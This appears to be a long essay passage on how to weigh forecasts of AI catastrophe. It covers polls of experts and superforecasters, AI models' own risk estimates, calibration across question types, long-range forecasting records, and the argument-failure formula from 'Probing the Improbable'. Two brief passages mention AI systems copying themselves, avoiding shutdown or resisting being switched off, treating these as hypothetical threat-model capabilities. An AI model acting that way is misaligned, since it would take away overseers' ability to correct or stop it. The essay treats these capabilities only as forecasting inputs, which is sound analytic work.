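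| Median estimate of an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, with no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional estimates test open-mindedness better than a debate does. An expert who gives 2% in one scenario and 10% in the other has already said which developments would raise the estimate and by how much. In 2030 the institute can check whether the panelists changed their estimates as they said they would.

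The same poll is a reason not to treat low estimates of extinction as a sign of complacency. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

Some estimates for "catastrophe" are much higher. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers over three rounds. They judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organizations and governments took no additional precautions. Among the five risks they ranked most severe, "dangerous capabilities" had the highest probability, at 21.5%.

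That isn't directly comparable to the standing panel's 0.3% by 2030, because Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They counted anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible harm on a comparable scale, while the panel's threshold of 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

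AI systems now make such estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a website that publishes the median forecast of four leading AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast for the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are at least twice the experts' medians. The website publishes new forecasts every week, which may be why Harford had a lower figure for 2050.

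### Why agreement among AI models is weak evidence

In November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put the question from the 2023 researcher survey to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The surveyed researchers' answers had varied five times as much.

Kauk warns that the models are unlikely to have judged the question independently. Their training data probably included published polls of experts, and 18% of their written explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also shape what models say about sensitive subjects, perhaps in similar ways. Readers could easily give the models' agreement too much weight, because the models come from 33 developers, were trained on far more text than any person could read, and agree on a number that is neither alarmist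 nor dismissive.

When models share sources, a large sample of them provides much less information than its size suggests. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the average of 241 models would be about as informative as the average of two independent ones. Averaging even 241 fully independent answers would cancel out only random errors. If most writing about AI exaggerates or understates the danger, models trained on it could agree closely on a figure that is much too high or much too low.

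The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has a similar weakness. Each model chooses its own web searches and reads its own sources, but all four models at the launch came from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their forecasts still differed. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

AI systems have good records on traditional forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers still have to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. Among human forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

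Despite the overall agreement, Kauk also found that more expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Kauk treats price as a rough guide to ability. Models that reasoned for longer gave much the same estimate but a higher upper end for the range around it. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. This may be because they understand AI better or because they were trained on more of the same polls. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change.

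Avoiding both extremes does not make an estimate of 10% more likely to be calibrated. A program that answered "10%" to every question would be perfectly consistent and never seem rash, but it would be calibrated only if one in ten of the events it was asked about happened. Giving 10% for each of many risks can also imply a high combined probability. If the 18 risks that Saeri and colleagues' experts rated at 10% or more were independent, and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the figure implied by those answers is lower, but it could still be far higher than someone who gave 10% for each risk had in mind.

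## Whether calibration results carry over to a one-time, long-range question

Someone who is too sure about the length of the Nile may also be too sure about AI, but errors on one kind of question are a guide to errors on another only if the two kinds are similar in relevant ways. The argument for moderating Ana's 99% and Ben's 0.1% depends on the assumption that they are, because its evidence comes from quiz answers and short-range forecasts.

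### When a record carries over

Statisticians call a set of judgments exchangeable when their order doesn't affect what you expect. If you know only that a forecaster got eight out of ten right, each of the ten is equally likely to be one of the two misses. An eleventh judgment is exchangeable with these if you have no reason to think it more likely to be a miss than any other. The forecaster must have formed it in the same way as the others, with similar information and care. The claim being judged must also come from a similar mix of true and false claims, which is easier to overlook.

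Suppose Dora, a fact-checker, says "practically certain" about 40% of the true claims she checks and 2% of the false ones. She is then 20 times as likely to say it about a true claim as about a false one. She is equally good at telling true claims from false ones in three fields, and she checks 1,000 claims in each.

| Kind of claim | Share that are true | True claims she calls practically certain | False claims she calls practically certain | How often she is right |
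| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local election results | 90% | 360 | 2 | 99% |
| Politicians' statistics | 50% | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| Miracle cures | 1% | 4 | about 20 | 17% |

If Dora takes "practically certain" to mean 95%, she is perfectly calibrated about politicians' statistics, somewhat underconfident about election results and very overconfident about cures, so she needs a different correction in each field. The bottom row follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a cure works start at 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 20 when she says she is "practically certain" gives 20 to 99, which is a probability of 17%.

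Dora could avoid the problem by demanding much stronger evidence before she calls a cure practically certain. Some forecasters do this, but we can find out whether Dora does only by checking her results on cures.

If Ana's 99% is evidence of the same strength, 20 to 1, turning it into a probability still requires the share of claims like hers that are true, and people disagree about which claims are like hers. No new technology has ever wiped out humanity, so someone who compares AI with other technologies might start at 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares it with the arrival of humans, after which many large animals died out, might start at 1 in 4. Ana's claim would raise the first person's probability to 2% and the second's to 87%. The difference comes from the choice of reference class (the set of past cases used to judge a new one), and calibration studies don't show which one to use.

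### How AI catastrophe differs from the questions in the tests

Most of the tests used questions whose answers researchers could look up or wait for. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot be tested this way. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. By their account it has not arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. The nearest substitute they cite is an older analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions resembled both non-experts' predictions and past predictions that had already failed.

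Those predictions could be checked once their dates passed, but a forecast about 2100 gives the forecaster no feedback for more than seventy years. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know about AI but not necessarily about forecasting, that superforecasters have the opposite problem, and that there is no data on how much weight each group deserves. They also warn that someone who is well calibrated on precise, short-range questions may be badly calibrated on vague, long-range ones. This is plausible, but they have no resolved forecasts of AGI to test it on.

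Forecasts about AI may also change the outcome, unlike guesses about the length of the Nile. The review's example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips. The industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A warning could instead help prevent what it predicts. Suppose the risk is 99% if governments do nothing, but Ana persuades them to act and humanity survives. Her forecast would look badly wrong. Her influence would be a fair excuse if she had said "99% unless governments act", but she gave 99% as her overall probability, which should already include the chance that people listen to her.

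If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Imagine 1,000 civilizations that each face a 10% risk of extinction. About 100 die out and 900 survive. In each of the 900, a forecaster who correctly said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, Ben gets 0.000001 and Ana gets 0.98. Ben scores better than the accurate forecaster in every surviving civilization, so a good record on extinction forecasts is very weak support for giving low probabilities. Lesser catastrophes don't have this problem, because if AI killed 10% of humanity, the survivors could still score the forecasts.

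### Records of long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts that covered ten years or more and concluded that one can learn very little from them about how accurate such forecasts tend to be. Many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Others were precise enough, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But the forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and nobody can measure calibration without them. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known forecasting exercises checked the results afterward.

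A better test came from Tetlock's early work with experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change or regions would break away. By 2022, all the outcomes were known.

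| Average probability given, 25 years ahead | Nuclear weapons: experts | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: experts | Borders: others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To changes that happened | 72% | 52% | 37% | 41% |
| To changes that did not happen | 9% | 13% | 14% | 14% |

People can predict some things 25 years ahead. On both subjects, both groups did better than a rule that set every country's probability of change to the true overall frequency, even though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. Expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders.

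The errors also went in opposite directions. Over 25 years, the forecasters overestimated the probability of nuclear weapons spreading by about six percentage points on average and underestimated the probability of border changes by about three. A correction learned from the nuclear forecasts would have made the border forecasts worse.

Long-range forecasts can also reveal an error that quizzes can't. If the risk is 10% in each five-year period, it is 41% over 25 years. Most forecasters who began at 10% or more did not raise their estimates for later dates that much. They may have stuck too closely to their first number, or expected the danger to fade.

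Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. As in Tetlock's main study, the forecasters also had to round small probabilities, and 65% of all answers were 0. The results therefore can't show how often an event happens within 25 years when forecasters have carefully considered it and given it a 0.1% probability.

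The question closest to AI catastrophe was whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. In 1997, the experts on nuclear proliferation gave this an 11% chance within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave it 18%. It didn't happen, so the experts scored better. But Tetlock and his co-authors calculated that if it had happened in the first ten years, the experts would have scored worse. They also note that history runs only once, so nobody can tell whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack is 28%, so the lack of an attack is only modest evidence against even a risk that high.

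The experts gave a 40% chance for the next hundred years and the others gave 42%, so even someone who was sure that the experts were better forecasters would have learned almost nothing about the century from knowing that.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts gave very different odds of extinction by 2100, also asked short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants did not beat two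 simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

Both groups badly underestimated how well AI would perform. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
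| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same general advances in AI helped with all four, so this counts against the forecasters less than four separate surprises would. It is still a poor result, and the superforecasters, who also gave the lower estimates of extinction from AI, did worse.

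Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and this made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate, so a general rule to expect faster progress would not have helped with both.

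The more accurate participants did not share a view about extinction, and accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of any of the long-term risks. Agreement among them would have been a reason to take their view more seriously. A real link might still exist, since 38 questions measure individual skill only roughly. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

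### Why being wrong about capabilities is not being wrong about catastrophe

People have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters' error about AI progress doesn't by itself show that their low estimates of extinction are wrong.

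But a forecast of extinction, like Soares's, combines the chance that someone builds sufficiently powerful AI with the chance of extinction if they do (leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems). Suppose Ben's 0.1% comes from a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.2% chance of extinction given powerful AI. If he becomes certain that powerful AI is coming, his estimate rises to 0.2%. It can't rise further unless he also raises his estimate of the chance of extinction given powerful AI.

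The skeptics in the institute's 2023 project had even less room to raise their forecast, because they already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of being built by 2100. Raising that to 100% would by itself increase their estimate of the risk by only a ninth. Their low risk estimates depend on what they think would happen after someone builds powerful AI, and test scores provide little evidence about that. Faster progress might still make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument.

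Some capabilities bear on the danger more directly, such as an AI's ability to copy itself and avoid being shut down. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said the skeptics saw about a 1% chance that AI would be found to have this ability by 2030. If it were, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. An error about this capability would count against their view of the risk, because they said beforehand that they would change their estimate.

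Successful forecasts of AI capabilities give little support to people worried about catastrophe either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were much worse at forecasting AI's effects in the world. They expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined $16 billion in annual revenue, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

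So accuracy in forecasting test scores did not carry over to revenue or public opinion, even over one year and with the same forecasters. In the survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later.

### "Unique" events and ordinary minds

Someone who wants Ana and Ben to moderate their probabilities can fairly reply that people judge unprecedented events with the same brains they use for everything else. If people are too certain about causes of death, elections and wars, it would be odd if they weren't also too certain about AI. Every event is also unique if you describe it in enough detail, but people can still learn from their record on elections even though no two elections are the same.

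This reply is correct but limited, and Dora's example suggests a way to measure the limit. In the US intelligence tournament, forecasts made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time. If the two possible answers to each question were equally likely beforehand, a forecaster's certainty raised the odds of the chosen answer from even to 84 to 16, or about 5 to 1. The table shows how a listener who knows nothing about Ana's and Ben's reasons should change their estimate if the pair's near-certainty deserves the same weight.

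| Listener's estimate beforehand | After hearing only Ana | After hearing only Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 37% | 2% |
| 50% | 84% | 16% |

If the listener had treated Ana's 99% as 99-to-1 evidence for her claim, the probability in the first row would have risen from 1% to 50%. General unreliability is therefore a good reason not to change an estimate very much based on the unsupported claim of someone with no relevant record. It doesn't settle where the listener should start, which matters more than anything else in the table.

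The 5 to 1 figure is a guess for a question like this. It could be too high, because many of the tournament's forecasters had training and they learned the answers within months. It could also be too low, because the tournament's worst errors came from people who claimed certainty soon after a question opened, while Ana may have thought about AI for years.

Treating every near-certain "no" as only 84% reliable would also lead to absurd results. If a careful forecaster gave 0.1% to each of ten unrelated threats to humanity, correcting each to 16% would put the chance of at least one disaster at 83%. Some of the ten may deserve far more than 0.1%, but the forecaster would have to examine the threats themselves to find out which.

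Ana can't apply the table to herself, because she has more evidence than her own stated probability. Her 99% already takes into account her starting estimate and everything she has read since. She can still learn from the research that people who felt as sure as she does often had a mistake somewhere in their reasoning, and that feeling sure did not help them find it.

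## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Ana can allow for a mistake she hasn't found by estimating how likely she is to have made one. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula for using that estimate. The paper is about tiny probabilities of disaster, such as the risk that a physics experiment destroys the Earth, but the formula applies to any probability that comes from an argument.

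Suppose the experts behind a safety report put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. They are entitled to that number only if their reasoning is sound. Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the reasoning is sound. If the disaster happens, either A is true or it isn't, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

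P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, which is the experts' figure of one in a billion. P(not A) is the probability that the argument fails because it contains a false premise, a missing factor or a mistake. P(X|not A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument fails.

Ord and colleagues try one in a thousand for both the chance that the report contains a flaw and the chance of disaster if it does. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the case where the report is flawed, so if the disaster did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report contained a flaw.

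### Mistakes that a wider range doesn't cover

Analysts usually allow for uncertainty by varying a model's inputs, or parameters, but this doesn't help if the model itself is wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's temperature and heat conduction that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. A range like Kelvin's can cover doubts about how fast rock conducts heat, but it couldn't cover radioactive decay, a source of heat that nobody knew about.

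Collecting more data also reduces only some kinds of doubt. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes a system that responds correctly to 4,602 test demands in a row. If the tests resemble real use and the testers would notice any failure, they can be 99% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Further successful tests would raise that confidence above 99%, but would not reduce the chance that the tests are unrealistic.

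Ord and colleagues look for flaws in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and in the calculation. Kelvin lacked part of the theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had the theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

Measured error rates in science depend heavily on what counts as an error. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Hospital staff get roughly 1% to 2% of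 drug doses wrong.

The retraction figures probably understate how often papers have serious flaws, since journals never retract many bad papers. The 11% is probably too high, because a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion. None of these figures comes from arguments about the future of AI, which nobody can check by repeating a calculation, so Ana and Ben have no measured failure rate to use.

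### The collider safety arguments

Before physicists started a collider on Long Island around 2000, some people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

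The argument overlooked the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this flaw five years after the collider started running. Their upper limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original, so the conclusion held even though the original argument had failed.

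Johnson's *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any black holes would quickly evaporate, but nobody had observed this, and a pioneer of the theory questioned it the next year. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that even black holes that didn't evaporate would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Johnson criticizes CERN but says that none of this makes the LHC dangerous.

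Ord and colleagues asked how safe the LHC would have to be if the safety argument were wrong. For illustration, they supposed that society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it were wrong would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

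The figure may be less bold than they suggest. A proof that something is harmless can be flawed in many ways, and in most of those cases the thing is still harmless, as the Long Island case illustrates. But this is a claim about P(X|not A), and it needs its own support.

### Inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, applied similar reasoning to elections. Suppose a model gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and you know nothing else about the election. Alexander would be much less sure than the model's figure implies, because there is more than a one-in-a-billion chance that a political scientist got completely confused, a programmer wrote a disastrous bug, or someone on the staff swapped the two candidates' chances. The model's figure is the confidence level inside the argument,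 and the level outside it is the confidence you should have after allowing for such errors.

Any reason to distrust the model should move you part of the way back to the probability you would have given without it. Without the model you would have given the incumbent 50%, so a 1% chance that the model has failed lowers the incumbent's chance to about 99.5%. One objection is that a flawed model could just as easily have been too cautious, so there is no reason to lower the number. Alexander responds that if someone had hallucinated an angel announcing the same odds, nobody would accept them on the grounds that they were as likely to be too low as too high.

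Some forecasters publish doubts of this kind about their own models. Before the 2020 US presidential election, *So what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020) listed "good reasons not to believe our numbers", including the model's past calibration problems with state results and other people's lower forecasts. Biden's win is weak evidence for 96%, because he would probably also have won if the right number had been 80%.

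### What a 10% chance of failure does to Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana's 99% and Ben's 0.1% are both levels of confidence inside an argument, and each argument has a 10% chance of failure. Write q for P(X|not A), the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 if the argument has failed. Then

Ana: 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × q = 89.1% + 0.1q

Ben: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × q = 0.09% + 0.1q.

| If the argument fails, the probability of extinction is | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
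| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 89.1% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 89.2% | 0.19% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 1.09% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 5.09% |
| 100% | 99.1% | 10.09% |

The formula moves each estimate a tenth of the way toward q, in percentage points rather than log-odds. Without a value for q, it shows only that Ana's estimate lies between 89.1% and 99.1%, and Ben's between 0.09% and 10.09%. Ana stays very pessimistic in every row. Her estimate would fall to 50% only if her argument had at least a 49.5% chance of failing, even if failure guaranteed survival. Ben's highest figure is 112 times his lowest, so his estimate depends almost entirely on what he thinks would happen if his argument were wrong.

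The top row doesn't apply to Ana, because refuting an argument for extinction doesn't prove that people would survive. Suppose her argument assumes that AI systems will resist attempts to switch them off, and this turns out to be false. Somebody could still use an obedient AI to build a weapon that kills everyone. Similarly, a flaw in Ben's argument for safety wouldn't make extinction certain, so the bottom row is only a worst case for him.

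Safety engineers sometimes use that worst case. Bishop and colleagues examine a habit of reasoning in which an engineer who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands concludes that it is safe to assume one failure in 1,000. But this leaves a 1% chance that the engineer is wrong. If the engineer knows nothing about the failure rate in that case, the system might fail on every demand, so the overall probability of failure could be as high as about 1 in 100, ten times the supposedly cautious figure.

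### More than one argument

A second argument for the same conclusion can help, because both have to fail before the conclusion loses its support. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failure, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%.

Suppose instead that both arguments rely on the same premise, such as that developers will keep using today's training methods, and that this premise has an 8% chance of being false. Each argument's other steps raise its total chance of failing to 10%. The chance that both fail is then about 8%, so the second argument barely helps. The table assumes that one sound argument is enough to support Ana's 99% or Ben's 0.1%.

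| | One argument | Two independent arguments | Two arguments with a shared premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that all fail | 10% | 1% | 8% |
| Ana's range | 89.1% to 99.1% | 98.0% to 99.0% | 91.0% to 99.1% |
| Ben's range | 0.09% to 10.09% | 0.10% to 1.10% | 0.09% to 8.1% |

Shared mistakes are common in practice. One of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Johnson quotes the director of the laboratory that built it, who was "dumbfounded" that four engineering reviews had also missed the error. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing it, all four would have missed it only once in 10,000 times. Polls can also fail together. The Princeton Election Consortium gave Donald Trump about a 1% chance of winning in 2016, and Stitch Fix's *Be Wrong the Right Number of Times* (2016) suggests that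 one reason was that the polls were off in the same direction.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies software whose makers have tested it and proved mathematically that it meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof establishes the wrong thing, and the testers may well accept wrong behavior as correct. In one fairly plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt about safety to a third of what it had been. In others, a successful proof lowered confidence. This could happen if, say, an undemanding specification makes the tests easier to pass and the proof easier to complete, so that success at both is a reason to suspect the specification.

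We can't be certain that two arguments are independent. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident from a separate analysis. If the two are independent, the doubts multiply (5% × 10% = 0.5%) and the engineer can be 99.5% confident. But the engineer is only 90% sure that they are independent, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%.

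This is less than the 95% from testing alone. The last step adds nothing for the case where independence fails, although the engineer would still have the test results. If those results still support 95%, the overall figure is 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Engineers may have good reasons to be that cautious when certifying software, but Ana and Ben are trying to find the right probability, so they should include the second term.

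### Counting the same doubt twice

Ana may object that she has already allowed for mistakes. Suppose her argument, if sound, makes extinction 99.9% likely. She thinks the argument has a 1% chance of failing, and that extinction would be 10% likely in that case, so the formula gives 99.0%. A critic who applies the same discount to her 99% gets 98.1%, but counts the same doubt twice. This double counting matters more for Ben. If his argument gives 0.01% and he has already raised this to 0.1% to allow for errors, repeating the adjustment nearly doubles his estimate, to 0.19%.

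The forum essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends separating what someone believes "by my lights" (80%, for example) from what they believe all things considered, including the views of equally well-informed people (60%). It adds that the first number is usually more useful to publish, because others can combine it with their own. Anyone who follows this advice will publish a more extreme probability than the one they hold all things considered. People rarely make clear which of the two numbers they are giving.

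The objection, however, commits Ana to high confidence in her argument. If 99% is her final figure and she would put extinction at 10% without her argument, the argument can have at most a 1.1% chance of failure. Otherwise her overall estimate would be below 99%, even if extinction were certain whenever the argument was sound. Similarly, if Ben would put extinction at 5% without his argument, its chance of failure can be at most 2%. A critic can fairly ask them to defend those limits. If the first discount was too small, the remedy would be to replace it, not to add another.

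### Doubts about the doubt

If Ana has to allow for errors in her argument, it seems she must also allow for errors in the 10%, then for errors in that allowance, and so on without end. David Hume thought such a series of doubts would reduce any belief to nothing.

Uncertainty about the 10% failure rate need not change the result. If Ana thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average is 10%, and with q fixed she gets the same answer as before. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) shows that ordinary probabilities from a single joint distribution can always replace probabilities of probabilities. But that distribution must include the failure rate and q together. For example, Ben might think the true pair is equally likely to be a 5% failure rate with a q of 10% or a 15% failure rate with a q of 50%. The second term then averages 4%. If he averaged the failure rate and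 q separately and then multiplied them, he would get 3%.

In *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011) argue that even infinitely many levels of doubt leave a definite probability. Suppose, for illustration, that each of Ana's judgments has a 95% chance of being right if the next check on it is right, and a 60% chance if that check is wrong. With one level of checking, she is 95% confident that her argument is sound. With two levels she is 93.3% confident, and with three 92.6%. Her confidence never falls below 92.3%, however many levels she adds.

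More doubt doesn't always mean less confidence, either. Roush, Allen and Herbert point out in *Skepticism about Reasoning* (2012) that doubting an earlier doubt can restore some confidence in the original belief. If Ana decides that 10% was an overreaction, her estimate can go back up. The direction and size of each correction depend on the facts of the case.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the probability of disaster in their example is 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million. This is still a hundred times the figure in the safety report.

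### Extreme probabilities that survive

A very small probability can be justified even if every argument might be wrong. For example, Bob has a one in a billion chance of winning a fair lottery with a billion players. Alexander treats this as an exception, but the formula gives the right answer without one. If someone rigged the lottery, the argument that it was fair fails, but Bob's chance is still one in a billion unless we have some reason to think they rigged it for him in particular. P(X|A) and P(X|not A) are equal, so the chance that the argument is wrong doesn't change the result.

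Ord and colleagues consider a more far-fetched case, the chance that dropping a pencil destroys the world. Nobody can completely rule it out, but it seems just as likely that *not* dropping the pencil would destroy the world, so the worry gives no reason to keep holding the pencil. This reply addresses what to do, not how probable the disaster is, but it does mean that the formula doesn't rule out every action that we can imagine causing a disaster.

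An estimate can therefore stay extreme after the formula is applied in two ways. The argument may be so reliable that allowing for error barely changes the estimate, as with a short piece of arithmetic that many people have checked. Or the probability may be about as extreme even if the argument is wrong, as it is for Bob. Ben could defend his 0.1% in the second way if he had separate grounds for thinking extinction by 2100 was about that unlikely. Ana would need grounds for thinking extinction was almost certain even if her own case for it was wrong.

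## Which value a humble estimate should move toward

Suppose Ana and Ben both accept that they may be wrong and adopt the same rule, the argument-failure formula with a 10% chance of failure:

new estimate = 0.9 × own estimate + 0.1 × anchor.

Here the anchor is the probability of extinction if the argument fails. The table changes only the anchor.

| Anchor | Possible source | Ana, starting from 99% | Ben, starting from 0.1% |
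| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | An even split between extinction and survival | 94.1% | 5.1% |
| 5% | The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey | 89.6% | 0.59% |
| 0.01% | A ceiling on the natural risk of extinction per century | 89.1% | 0.091% |

The choice of anchor again affects Ben's estimate far more than Ana's. An anchor of 0.01% lowers his estimate, making it more extreme even though he was trying to be humble.

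### Even odds from ignorance

The usual defense of 50% as the anchor is the principle of indifference, which goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century. Under this principle, you should give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to think one is more likely than another.

The principle works well for dice. If all you know about a die is that it has six faces, swapping the labels on two faces wouldn't change your information, so it shouldn't change your probabilities. Each face must therefore get one sixth. If you instead gave 50% to rolling a 2 and 50% to not rolling a 2, you would have to give 50% to every other face as well, as *what makes a probability question well defined part ii* points out. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* gets the same contradiction from colors. Someone who knows nothing about a thing's color might give even odds to its being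 red, to its being black, and to its being blue. Those probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the three can be true.
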